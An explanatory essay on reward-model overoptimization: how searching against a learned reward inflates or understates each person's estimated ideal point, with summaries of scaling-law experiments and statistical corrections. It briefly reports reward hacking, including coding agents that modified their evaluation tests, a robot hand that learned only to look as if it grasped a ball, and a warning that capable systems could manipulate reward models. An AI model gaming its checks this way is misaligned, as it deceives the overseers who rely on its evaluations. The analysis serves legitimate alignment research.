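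More comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but the researchers found no simple formula for this relationship. Below roughly 2,000 comparisons, proxies did little better than chance. At 2,000, the average test loss was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss only to 0.684, while training once on 8,000 different ones reduced it to 0.655. So if Ben makes too few comparisons, longer training will not make up for it.

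The two formulas describe the true utility of the chosen policy, whereas the AI would record the proxy score as the person's ideal point. Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for that score. Their curves also don't show the true maximum, which must be at least as high as the peak of the gold curve. The final proxy score minus that peak is therefore an upper limit on how much the proxy score overstates the true maximum. Picking the best of the same candidates by gold score would have measured this more directly.

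### Policies unlike any the person has judged

If independent normal errors were the only problem, the gold score would rise whenever the proxy score did. It fell, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the proxies also had another kind of error, which they call extremal. A strong search reaches responses unlike any in the training data, where the patterns the model learned may no longer hold. If Ana nearly always preferred the longer answer in her comparisons, her model may reward length without limit, and the search will find answers far longer than she wants.

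One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a muddled description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Going from 10 to 30,000 responses quadrupled the proxy score but hardly changed the gold score. Results for single prompts are much more erratic than the averages.

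Even rare extremal errors can do a lot of damage. Suppose Carla's model rates 990 of the 1,000 policies exactly right and overrates the other 10 by 4 units each. It predicts at least 98 percent of her choices between random pairs, and its errors have a standard deviation of only 0.4, less than in Ana's model. But the highest rating almost always belongs to one of those 10 policies, and that rating averages 5.54. Carla's true ideal point is 3.24, so the inflation is 71 percent, and the chosen policy is worth only 1.54 to her. Testing the model on ordinary comparisons would reveal almost none of this inflation.

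*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with a proxy that matched the true reward except at the extreme high end of the proxy's scores. The true reward under best-of-n still eventually fell as n grew.

Weaker models may be more prone to such errors. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. The trained model's probabilities imply a reward for each response. This implied reward depended more on response length in smaller models. Among models of the same size, its accuracy in predicting preferences was only weakly related to the quality of the model's responses.

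### What later experiments confirmed and changed

This rise and fall of true utility is common. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes. Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using three direct methods, and used GPT-4 to judge the results. Quality rose and then fell as the KL budget grew, and the smallest models declined soonest. The 2022 formula designed for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well. With large budgets, the models often peaked after only a quarter of the training data.

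*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern when the rewards came from written scoring criteria. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 percent. If the two percentages are comparable, the inflation was at most about 41 percentage points, because at least one policy achieved a gold score of 31.2 percent.

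Unlike the gold model in the 2022 experiment, people sometimes give contradictory answers. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) simulated human annotators with language models and compared the results with those from real human feedback. Labels from GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another (65 versus 66 percent), but gave misleading results about overoptimization. To reproduce what happened with human feedback, the researchers used 13 simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studied overoptimization with 25 and 35 percent label noise. Inconsistent answers are therefore part of the real problem, and some people answer less consistently than others.

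A lack of data also appears to make overoptimization worse. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), a proxy trained on 20,000 comparisons was less accurate than one trained on a larger dataset, and overoptimization began earlier with it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied the formula for data that was missing in 2022. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and used best-of-n with n up to 8,192. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best true reward that a search can achieve grows roughly as

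√(min(log M, K)).

The KL budget limits how strongly the search can favour good responses. The comparisons impose a separate limit, because M of them cover at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest. If true rewards are normally distributed, the best of N responses is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, so the highest reward the comparisons can reveal grows very slowly with M. In the simplest form of the formula, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only 40 percent.

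For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best gold score and log M explained 99.0 percent, so the experiment could hardly distinguish between them. Both fitted far better than √M (80.3 percent) or M (57.1 percent). The same trend appeared when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

This formula also concerns true utility rather than the recorded rating. If designers get a lower limit on Ben's ideal point by having him judge the policy the search found, that limit is likely to be lower the fewer comparisons he has made.

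Aouad and colleagues also found that gold scores need not follow a normal distribution. The scores for the four prompts they examined were skewed towards low values, which usually means that very good responses are rarer than a normal distribution would predict. Noise would then make up more of a high rating than in Ana and Ben's example, and the inflation would be greater.

### When the estimate is too low

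The proof of the optimizer's curse assumes unbiased estimates, but reward models' scores are often biased toward the average. Engineers regularize the models, for example by penalizing extreme scores or stopping training early, so a model with little evidence gives all outcomes similar scores. The learned maximum can then be lower than the true one.

Suppose the AI shrinks every rating in the two-person example to the part expected to be real. Ana's highest rating falls from 3.62 to 2.90 and Ben's from 4.58 to 2.29. These ratings correctly predict what the chosen policies are worth, but they understate Ana's true ideal point by 11 percent and Ben's by 29 percent. Ben's error is still larger, but his ideal point is now underestimated instead of overestimated, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would favour Ana instead.

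A model that has learned almost nothing could give an even lower estimate. Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy's scores so that its predictions matched the gold model's preferences as closely as possible. If a model predicted no better than chance, this rescaling would make nearly all its scores equal. A person who had made only a few hundred comparisons would then seem to have almost nothing to gain from the AI.

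A cautious search has a similar effect. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, observe that best-of-n increasingly relies on the extreme upper tail of scores, where a reward model may be least reliable, but they show that very cautious selection can miss excellent responses. Another precaution is to choose a policy using half of the data and rate it using the other half. According to *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022), this tends to underestimate the maximum, because the chosen policy may not be the best one. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, states that no unbiased estimator of the maximum exists, so there is no general way to avoid both overestimation and underestimation.

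The objection shows that the learned maximum is not always too high, but regularization gives little protection against extremal errors. Carla's model is accurate on the whole, so its average error would justify reducing her ratings by only about 14 percent, which would still leave her highest rating almost 50 percent above her true ideal point.

### Whether some people's maxima are more inflated than others'

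The gold model in the 2022 experiment represented a single person, and Aouad and colleagues also used just one. No published experiment appears to have compared the inflation of ideal points across many people. The claim that people with less data or noisier answers get more inflated estimates therefore rests on the mathematics and on experiments that varied the data for one gold model.

According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the usual gap between proxy and gold scores changes with the units and zero point of the proxy, so comparing it across people requires a common scale. For the rules based on shares, a suitable measure is each person's estimated ideal gain divided by their true ideal gain, with both in the same units. Researchers could measure this ratio by training several gold models to represent different people, giving each a different number of comparisons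 and amount of noise, and using gold scores to find the true best candidate for each.

Even that experiment would miss errors that arise because, as Gao and colleagues point out, people sometimes choose an option that only appears to be what they want. In an earlier experiment, a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. If Ana misjudges what she sees, even a perfect model of her choices can overstate her ideal point.

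Studies of personalized models suggest that the errors are unequal. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that reward hacking, in which an AI exploits a reward model's mistakes, may be worse in personalized systems because each user's feedback is limited and may cover a narrow range. Pooling data across users helps with the shortage but can introduce a bias. According to *PAFO* (2026), a reward model trained on everyone's data tends to learn the majority's preferences and represents users with unusual preferences poorly. If Ben belongs to a small minority, the search may find a policy that the majority would love and that the model rates highly for him too, in which case his recorded ideal point would reflect other people's preferences more than his own.

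The closest comparison across people is in *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026). Kim and Choi trained simulated robots for groups of 12 and 100 artificial users, each of whom preferred that the robot move in a certain way, such as running at a particular speed. Every reward model correctly predicted at least 90 percent of held-out preferences. They then measured the users' actual satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1.

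In one setting with 12 users, optimizing separately for each user gave an average satisfaction of 0.34. Users who wanted low speeds did fairly well, but satisfaction for a user who wanted a speed of 5 stayed at 0.001, even with eight times as much training. The search largely caused these low scores, since average satisfaction rose to 0.51 with the same reward models when the search could start from policies already trained for other users.

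Kim and Choi measured attained utility rather than inflation, but their results show how an estimate can be far too low for some people and not for others. If the search gets stuck on a policy that the model rates poorly, the recorded ideal point will be too low, however accurate the model is. In their experiments, this risk was greatest for users whose preferred behaviour was hard to reach from the starting policy.

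## Whether the estimate settles as the optimizer grows stronger

A weak search can leave some estimates too low, as in Kim and Choi's experiments. Designers could search harder until the recorded maximum stops changing, but a stronger search raises the maximum both by finding policies that are better for the person and by finding policies that the model overrates by more. Overrating can keep raising the maximum after the search has stopped finding better policies.

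### How the maximum grows with the search

Suppose the AI could carry out a million policies and, for both Ana and Ben, the policies' true utilities are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each then has a true ideal point of about 4.86. As before, the models' errors are normal and independent of true utility, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for Ana and 1 for Ben. The search draws n policies at random and keeps the one with the highest rating.

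| Policies drawn | KL divergence | Best true utility among them | Ana's highest rating | Ben's highest rating | True utility of Ben's top-rated policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.54 | 1.72 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.51 | 2.80 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.24 | 3.62 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 3.85 | 4.31 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

As the number of draws increases from 10 to 10,000, Ben's highest rating rises by 3.27, but the policy he would get improves by only 1.64, and the remaining 1.63 is error.

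This pattern follows from the tail of the normal distribution. A normal draw exceeds t standard deviations with a probability of roughly e^(−t²/2), so n draws contain about n × e^(−t²/2) values that high. This number falls to 1 when t = √(2 log n), so the highest draw is roughly that many standard deviations above the mean. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log n − 1, the highest rating grows roughly with the square root of the divergence.

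Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty follows the same law. If the ratings are normal with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy raises their average by some amount g without changing their spread. The KL divergence between two such distributions is g²/(2σ²), so

g = σ × √(2 × KL).

No policy at the same distance has a higher average rating. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* proves that this limit holds for any training algorithm, as long as the tails of the ratings are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

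The maximum keeps growing without limit, although each tenfold increase in the number of draws adds less than the one before (0.97, 0.73 and 0.61 in the third column), which could look like convergence. It grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling it takes about four times the divergence. In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores eventually grew roughly in line with √KL under both search methods, and that their fitted curves underestimated the scores at large KL divergences.

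With normal errors, however, the two estimates grow in proportion. Ben's is 1.26 times Ana's in every row of the table, so the compromise under relative utilitarianism or the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule doesn't change when the AI searches harder. Under the regret rule, Ben gets more as the AI searches harder, because the gap between the estimates widens from 0.46 to 1.14.

If the disagreement point were 2 units lower for both people, the ratio of their estimated ideal gains would rise from 1.12 at 10 draws to 1.18 at 10,000, slowly enough that designers could probably ignore the change.

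### Estimates that start too low and end too high

A weak search understates the ideal point even when the model overrates policies. With 10 draws, Ana's estimate is 65 percent too low and Ben's is 55 percent too low, because the search has missed nearly all the best policies. As the search grows stronger, each estimate passes the true value of 4.86 and keeps rising. Ben's passes it at about 2,000 draws and Ana's at about 85,000, so at 10,000 draws hers is still 11 percent too low while his is already 12 percent too high. If the search examined all million policies, Ana's estimate would be 12 percent too high and Ben's 41 percent too high, as in the earlier example.

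Designers can't tell from the ratings when an estimate passes the true value, so they can't stop the search there. They also can't assume that the errors from a weak search and a flawed model cancel out, because the point in the search where these errors cancel varies from person to person.

The search may also be stronger for one person than for another. If Ben's search got stuck early and did no better than 10 draws, while Ana's did as well as 10,000, his estimate would be half of hers instead of a quarter higher than hers. Searching harder would correct this imbalance but inflate both estimates further.

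### Errors with heavy tails

Normally distributed errors are rarely extreme, while heavy-tailed errors are usually small but occasionally very large. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. A standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which a draw exceeds x with probability 1/x^α for x of at least 1. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) derives the median of the largest of K such draws, which is about (K/log 2)^(1/α). When α is 3, this median is about 2.5 for 10 draws and 24 for 10,000.

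Suppose Ben's model has errors of this kind and Ana's has normally distributed errors. After the designers subtract his average error of 1.5, Ben's largest error grows from about 1 to about 23 as the number of draws rises from 10 to 10,000, while Ana's whole estimate grows only from 1.7 to 4.3. As the search continued, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would therefore give Ben more and more, and relative utilitarianism would give his preferences less and less weight, even though the AI could do no more for him than before.

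A KL budget doesn't prevent this. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if ratings have heavy tails, some policies have an average rating as high as one likes while staying as close as one likes to the starting policy. The construction has three steps:

1. Choose a high threshold t. Let the AI give responses rated above t with probability c/t, and otherwise behave as before.
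2. The average rating then rises by about c or more, because each of these rare responses has a rating above t.
3. The KL cost is roughly (c/t) × log(c/(t × P)), where P is the starting policy's probability of giving a response rated above t. With heavy tails, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks toward zero as t increases.

For Pareto ratings with α = 3, a threshold of one million and c = 10, the AI changes about one response in 100,000. This raises its average rating by at least 10, at a KL divergence of 0.0003. With normal ratings, the same divergence would allow a rise of 0.024 standard deviations. Ben would hardly notice the new policy, but his recorded ideal point could be almost any number, depending on where the search stopped.

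Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One model's ratings of 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked approximately normal. A targeted search found texts with higher ratings, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write them. Producing the highest-rated one in 1 percent of responses would have required a KL divergence of 13.35, enough for best-of-n with more than a million draws, but would have raised the average rating by less than 0.03. This suggests that the tails were light, although the researchers could search only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible texts.

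Light tails do not fully solve the problem. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit. Yet true utility fell in the 2022 experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true utility, for instance because the features that inflate ratings also make responses worse.

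*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail of the error distribution determines whether further optimization is useless or harmful. The proof assumes that the errors are independent of true utility. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption. If errors and true utility are jointly normal and true utility varies more than the errors, optimization still raises true utility, even if the two are correlated. But in an example with heavy-tailed errors that tend to be larger for worse outcomes, optimization drives true utility to its minimum.

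In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out what happens to true utility under best-of-n when that utility has an upper limit. The table compares their results with the growth of the recorded rating.

| Errors | Highest rating grows like | True utility of the top-rated policy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | √(log n) | approaches the best possible |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | log n | levels off below the best |
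| Pareto | n^(1/α) | returns to that of a random policy |
| Normal, with a wider spread for worse policies | √(log n) | can end below that of a random policy |

The recorded rating keeps growing in every row, even where true utility levels off or falls.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a formula for when the decline in the last row sets in. They consider problems whose answers are either right or wrong, and assume that the ratings of each kind are normal. If right answers have the higher average rating but wrong ones have the wider spread, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right answer at roughly

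n = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Wrong answers catch up after about 3,000 draws if their standard deviation is 1.25, but after only about 7 if it is 1.5. The amount of search a model can withstand is therefore very sensitive to how much its errors vary among bad answers.

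### What a given number of comparisons can support

The formula √(min(log M, K)), for the real improvement that M comparisons and a KL budget of K can support, is a simplified version of a precise ceiling. To derive it, Aouad and colleagues assume that the true utilities of different responses are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ, and that each response suits a given prompt with probability p. A larger p means that comparisons made for one prompt are more useful for others. They prove that no method can then improve on the average response by more than

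σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The proof derives the two limits separately:

- **The KL budget.** A standard inequality from information theory implies that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This expression is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).
- **The comparisons.** Of the responses that the comparisons cover, at most 2pM suit the prompt on average. Even if the AI knew which of these was best, its expected gain could not exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

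Suppose p is 0.01. With 2,000 comparisons, 1 + 2pM is 41 and the ceiling is about 2.7σ. With 200,000 comparisons, the ceiling is about 4.1σ, so a hundred times as much data raises it by only half. A stronger search does not raise either ceiling. The KL divergence of best-of-n reaches the limit set by the data at about 110 draws in the first case and 11,000 in the second.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a suitable method can come within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling when the KL budget and the dataset are large. Given M comparisons, the method compares every pair among roughly √(2M) responses and chooses using the resulting ranking. It also works with noisy answers. But the proof requires p√(2M) to be at least 4, which means at least 80,000 comparisons when p is 0.01. Someone who has made only 2,000 comparisons may get much less than 2.7σ.

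In their experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the researchers drew the 300,000 comparisons from 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and tested the proxies on 128 new prompts. Curves of the form a + b√(log M) fitted the larger proxies about as well as the smallest one, explaining 99 percent of the variation in the best gold score for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy and 97 percent for the 4-billion-parameter proxy. Without label noise, statistical tests also favoured √(log M) over log M for these two sizes, but could not do so for the smallest proxy. With noisy labels, the curves explained about 95 to 96 percent of the variation. Results were similar when the researchers replaced best-of-n with an idealized form of reinforcement learning.

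These fits support the shape of the law but not the exact ceilings. Each curve has two free parameters and only ten data points, and the experiment didn't measure p. The test prompts were also new, so the proxies must have generalized from other prompts, and the theory represents that generalization only through p.

If Ana's average rating rises above this ceiling on true utility, the excess must be error. A model that shrinks every rating to the part expected to be real would avoid this, because it would give an average rating to every response it had no information about. Its highest rating could never exceed the ceiling, so her estimate would settle. But the level at which it settled would depend on how much data she had supplied. With 200,000 comparisons, her estimate could be about 50% higher than Ben's with 2,000, even if the AI could help them both equally.

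### When the top-rated policy is worse than an uninformed one

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider the extreme case of an AI that knows its environment and perfectly maximizes a fixed learned objective. The objective is consequentialist, meaning it scores outcomes regardless of how the AI brings them about. They compare this AI with an uninformed policy, which is chosen without any information about the environment or the person's preferences. For a robot, this could be an untrained neural network that makes it fall over and lie still, leaving it useless but harmless. A highly capable robot with an arbitrary objective might instead rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

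The theorem shows how much information the learned objective must contain about the true one for the AI to reach a given level of true utility, called the safety threshold. The threshold lies between what optimizing an arbitrary objective would achieve and what the best uninformed policy would achieve. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- Designers fix the objective before the AI learns about its environment.
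- The true utilities of different outcomes are independent, so knowing one reveals nothing about another.
- What the AI can bring about is independent of what the person wants.

The required information is then at least D/q, where q is the largest probability with which a capable AI could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses. The first coin's probability of heads is the safety threshold, and the second's is the average true utility from optimizing an arbitrary objective, plus half the standard deviation of that utility.

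If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. The objective must then contain at least 2,300 bits about the person's preferences when q is one in a thousand, and 2.3 billion bits when q is one in a billion. A comparison between two options provides at most one bit, so Ben's 2,000 comparisons would be too few even in the first case. The factor 1/q arises because Ben has to express his preferences before anyone knows which outcomes will be attainable, so he needs to identify about 1/q good outcomes to expect that one of them will be.

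The independence assumption makes the theorem much less applicable to real preferences. If Ben dislikes one flooded garden, he probably dislikes most flooded gardens. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes with the same true utility. They argue that the requirement can stay just as large, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. But the extension still assumes that nothing learned about one group applies to another. A reward model trained on many people's comparisons may generalize much more widely, and the theorem doesn't establish how much information would be enough in that case.

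Where the theorem's conditions hold and the objective contains too little information, the policy with the highest learned utility is worse for Ben than an uninformed one, so calling it his ideal would be a mistake. The theorem doesn't determine how high that policy's learned utility is. If learned utility can't exceed 1, a strong enough search might find a policy rated close to 1 for nearly everyone. The estimates would then settle, but they would no longer reflect how much the AI could do for each person.

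Recording the rating is harmless in itself, because the AI doesn't have to carry out the policy. But the AI then uses the same learned utilities to search for a compromise, and that search can exploit the same errors. Marklund and colleagues also prove that weaker optimization can outperform the uninformed policy even with very little information, provided the objective is suitable and the best uninformed policies vary in value. They suggest updating the objective as the AI acts, but their theorem doesn't cover that case.

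### Evidence that stronger systems need not do worse

Gao and colleagues' 2022 finding that a larger policy was no more prone to overoptimization than a smaller one seems to suggest the opposite. They had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. They saw similar results with proxies of 12 million and 3 billion parameters, and the larger policy moved less far from its starting point in the same number of reinforcement learning steps.

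One explanation they offer is that a larger policy is a better model of how people respond to prompts. Optimization then starts from better responses but doesn't optimize harder against the reward model. If so, the finding doesn't conflict with the results above, which concern the strength of the search. In the same experiments, more search widened the gap between proxy and gold scores at both policy sizes. The finding still counts against the claim that any increase in an AI's capability makes its estimates of people's ideal points worse.

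Gao and colleagues warned that their scaling laws might break down once AI systems became capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. They thought their own models were too weak to do so. Marklund and colleagues point to recent reports of coding agents that modified the tests used to evaluate them.

Gui and colleagues provide broader evidence that many reward models withstand moderate search. They tested 13 models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-rated eighth of responses was at least as accurate as the average response. The six exceptions were all in code generation. With one of these models, accuracy was highest when it chose between two programs and 5.9 percentage points lower when it chose among 32. Three others, including one with 340 billion parameters, did worse than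 random selection however many programs they chose among.

Such tests can't show that a stronger search would be safe. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, where the errors had only slightly heavy tails, true utility was still rising at 512 draws, even though in theory it must eventually fall back to the level of a random policy. They also prove that a flaw confined to the highest-rated one-millionth of responses can change the average result of a 1,000-draw search by at most 0.1 percent of the range of true utility. But a search with several million draws would nearly always select one of those responses.

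## How far inflated estimates can be corrected

A defender of the attainable best can accept that optimization inflates the learned maximum and still keep the anchor. On this view, designers only need to improve their measurement of what the AI could do for Ana. They can limit the search to keep it from reaching policies the model badly overrates, or let it run and adjust the result.

How well a correction works depends on whether it removes only the inflation or the whole gap between the chosen policy's rating and the utility it attains. That gap also includes the policy's shortfall from the best policy. Removing all of it suits someone who plans to carry out the chosen policy. For someone who only needs the ideal point, meaning each person's best attainable utility, the correction should remove just the inflation, because removing the shortfall too makes the estimate too low.

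Most remedies serve the first purpose. The table applies several of them to the earlier example, in which the AI rates 1,000 policies, Ben's model is noisier than Ana's, and both people have a true ideal point of 3.24. All the numbers are averages.

| Remedy | What it estimates | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.62 | 4.58 |
| Shrink by the noise ratio | attained utility | 2.90 | 2.29 |
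| Choose with half the data, score with the other half | attained utility | 2.65 | 1.87 |
| Lower bound on the rating | a level the policy probably exceeds | 2.45 | 1.58 |
| Person judges the top-rated policy | attained utility | 2.90 | 2.29 |
| Person judges the 20 top-rated policies | the best of the 20 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Shrink by the square root of the noise ratio | true maximum | 3.24 | 3.24 |

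### Shrinking the rating

Multiplying Ben's highest rating by the noise ratio (the share of the ratings' variance that reflects true utility, here one half) gives 2.29, which is the right estimate of the chosen policy's value. As an estimate of his ideal point, however, 2.29 is too low by 0.95, while the uncorrected rating was too high by 1.34.

If the errors are normal, the same information allows a better correction. Multiplying the highest rating by the square root of the noise ratio estimates the ideal point, and Ben's estimate is 3.24. This corrects for noise but not for a weak search. If the AI had drawn only 10,000 of a million policies, the correction would give the best value among those drawn, 3.85, instead of the best among all million, 4.86.

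Designers have to estimate the noise ratio separately for each person. For Ben, they could train two models on separate halves of his comparisons and correlate the ratings. Halving the data doubles the error variance, so the correlation r would be about 1/3, and the standard formula 2r/(1 + r) gives a ratio of 1/2 for the full dataset. But errors that both models share, such as a preference for long answers, raise the correlation, so this method counts them as true utility. It also misses rare, large errors. The square-root correction would lower Carla's estimate by about 7 percent, when it is 71 percent too high.

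Shrinkage can also hurt people with unusual wishes. Berman and colleagues note that it biases the estimate downward when one option is far better than the rest. If Ana would like one garden far more than any other option, the correction wrongly attributes part of that garden's high estimate to chance.

### Scoring the choice with separate data

Another remedy is to choose a policy with one model and score it with a second model trained on different comparisons. If the second model's errors are unrelated to the choice and average zero, its score for the chosen policy is right on average. But splitting the data makes both models noisier. The policy chosen with Ben's first model is worth only 1.87 to him, and the second model's score for it has an error with a standard deviation of 1.4. Cross-fitting, which swaps the roles of the two halves and averages the results, reduces that standard deviation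 to about 1.

Splitting tends to underestimate the ideal point, and van Hasselt shows that this underestimate can be larger than the overestimate it replaces, as it is for both Ana and Ben in the table. The exception is when all the options on a menu are equally good, where splitting has no bias and the raw maximum can be most biased. No method is unbiased in every case, essentially because the way the true maximum depends on the options changes abruptly when a different one becomes best, while a reasonable estimator varies smoothly with the data.

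More seriously, two models trained on separate data can make the same mistakes. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates refugee placement in a setting where no assignment of refugees to cities could raise employment above the level from random assignment. Standard methods that use a model to evaluate the chosen assignment still reported gains of around 60 percent. A version that used bootstrapping, which refits the model to random resamples of the data, also reported large and stable gains.

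Bastani and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the models are accurate on test data, the original assignment was random, the model family includes the true model, and separate data are used for choosing and scoring. Regularization alone can cause it, because it pulls estimates toward the average wherever data are scarce. Suppose Ben has compared few gardens with ponds and would dislike most of them. Both of his models will score ponds as roughly average and so overrate a garden that combines his favourite flowers with a large pond. The researchers found 55 relevant papers in the journal *Management Science*, and all but two relied on model-based evaluation. The simulation doesn't show that real placement programmes fail. One of the teams whose methods they criticized later established gains without relying on a model's predictions.

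Such evaluation reweights real outcomes. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, used a trial that randomly assigned about 680,000 pharmacy patients to one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination or to no message. They trained a model on about 475,000 of the patients to predict which message would work best for each person. The model predicted that sending everyone their best message would raise the vaccination rate by 20 percent. They then estimated the gain from the 203,000 held-out patients, counting only those who happened to have received the message the model would have chosen and weighting each by one divided by the probability of that assignment. The estimated gain was 3.5 percent and was not statistically significant.

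Corrections of this kind improve the evaluation but not the policy. Bastani and colleagues therefore also changed the search to depart from the original random assignment only where the predicted gain was large relative to the uncertainty. The resulting policy's estimated gain was similar, about 3.5 percent, but this time statistically significant. An even more cautious policy achieved about half that gain with greater confidence. The drop from 20 to 3.5 percent is important for setting anchors because it measures the whole gap between the rating and the attained utility. The utility of the best possible assignment of messages could lie anywhere above the attained level.

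Reweighting needs data on the choices the new policy would make. Only about 4.5 percent of the held-out patients had received the message the model would have chosen for them, but that was still roughly 9,000 people. Ben's comparisons contain much less relevant data, because best-of-1,000 mostly returns responses from the top fraction of a percent of the starting policy's output, and he may have judged only a handful of those.

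### Corrections based on resampling

A bootstrap correction estimates the inflation by repeating the whole procedure on resampled data. Designers draw a new dataset from Ben's comparisons, allowing repeats, then refit the model and rerun the search. After perhaps 200 rounds, they calculate how far each round's highest rating exceeds the original highest rating, on average, and subtract that amount from the original. The result is an estimate of the true maximum. To estimate the attained utility instead, they compare each round's highest rating with the original model's rating of the policy that received it.

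Berman and colleagues tested these corrections and several others on simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants, running each setting 20,000 times. The best method for reducing inflation depended on the difference between the treatments, measured in standard deviations of individual outcomes:

- With no difference, cross-fitting had the least bias.
- With a difference of 0.2 to 0.5, the bootstrap did best.
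- With a difference of 0.8, the uncorrected maximum did best, since noise seldom changed the winner.

The uncorrected method also chose the better treatment most reliably in every setting, because it used all the data for the choice. In a second simulation, based on an online testing platform where 82 percent of treatments had no effect, cross-fitting again had the least bias when there were few treatments, but shrinkage and the bootstrap became more competitive as the number rose to ten.

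A language model can give thousands of nearly equivalent answers, and the bootstrap is least dependable when options are nearly tied. When options are exactly tied, the ordinary version doesn't converge on the right correction however much data there is. Modified versions do, but they depend on a setting designers must choose, and a bad choice can push the estimate below the truth. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) offers a "zoom correction" that adjusts the result less when few options compete for first place and more when many do. It can also be extended to estimate the value of the truly best option, which an ideal point requires.

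Resampling can reveal only the errors that change from one sample of Ben's comparisons to another. If none of his comparisons involved ponds, no resample will either, and every refitted model may overrate ponds.

### Cautious scores and cautious searches

Designers can discount high ratings during the search instead of correcting them afterwards. One approach scores each policy by a lower bound, such as its shrunken rating minus one standard deviation of the remaining uncertainty. That standard deviation is 0.71 for Ben and 0.45 for Ana, so their recorded values are 1.58 and 2.45, and Ben's anchor falls even further below Ana's. Lower bounds help an AI avoid bad policies, but as anchors they systematically understate what people could gain when there is little data about them.

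Ensembles handle errors like those in Carla's model better. Suppose designers train two models for her, and each overrates ten of the 1,000 policies, chosen independently at random. The chance that any policy is on both lists is only about one in ten, so taking the lower of the two ratings usually removes the error, and her recorded maximum falls from 5.54 to about 3.24. If both models overrate the same ten policies, the ensemble changes nothing. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that ensembles reduce reward hacking in language models but do not eliminate it, which suggests a mixture of the two cases. That paper's own method makes best-of-n more pessimistic using a single reward model, without retraining it.

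*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes another cautious method, soft best-of-n, which draws n candidates and picks one at random, favoring those with higher proxy scores. One parameter adjusts the method between a uniformly random pick and ordinary best-of-n, but designers can't tell from the proxy score alone where overoptimization begins.

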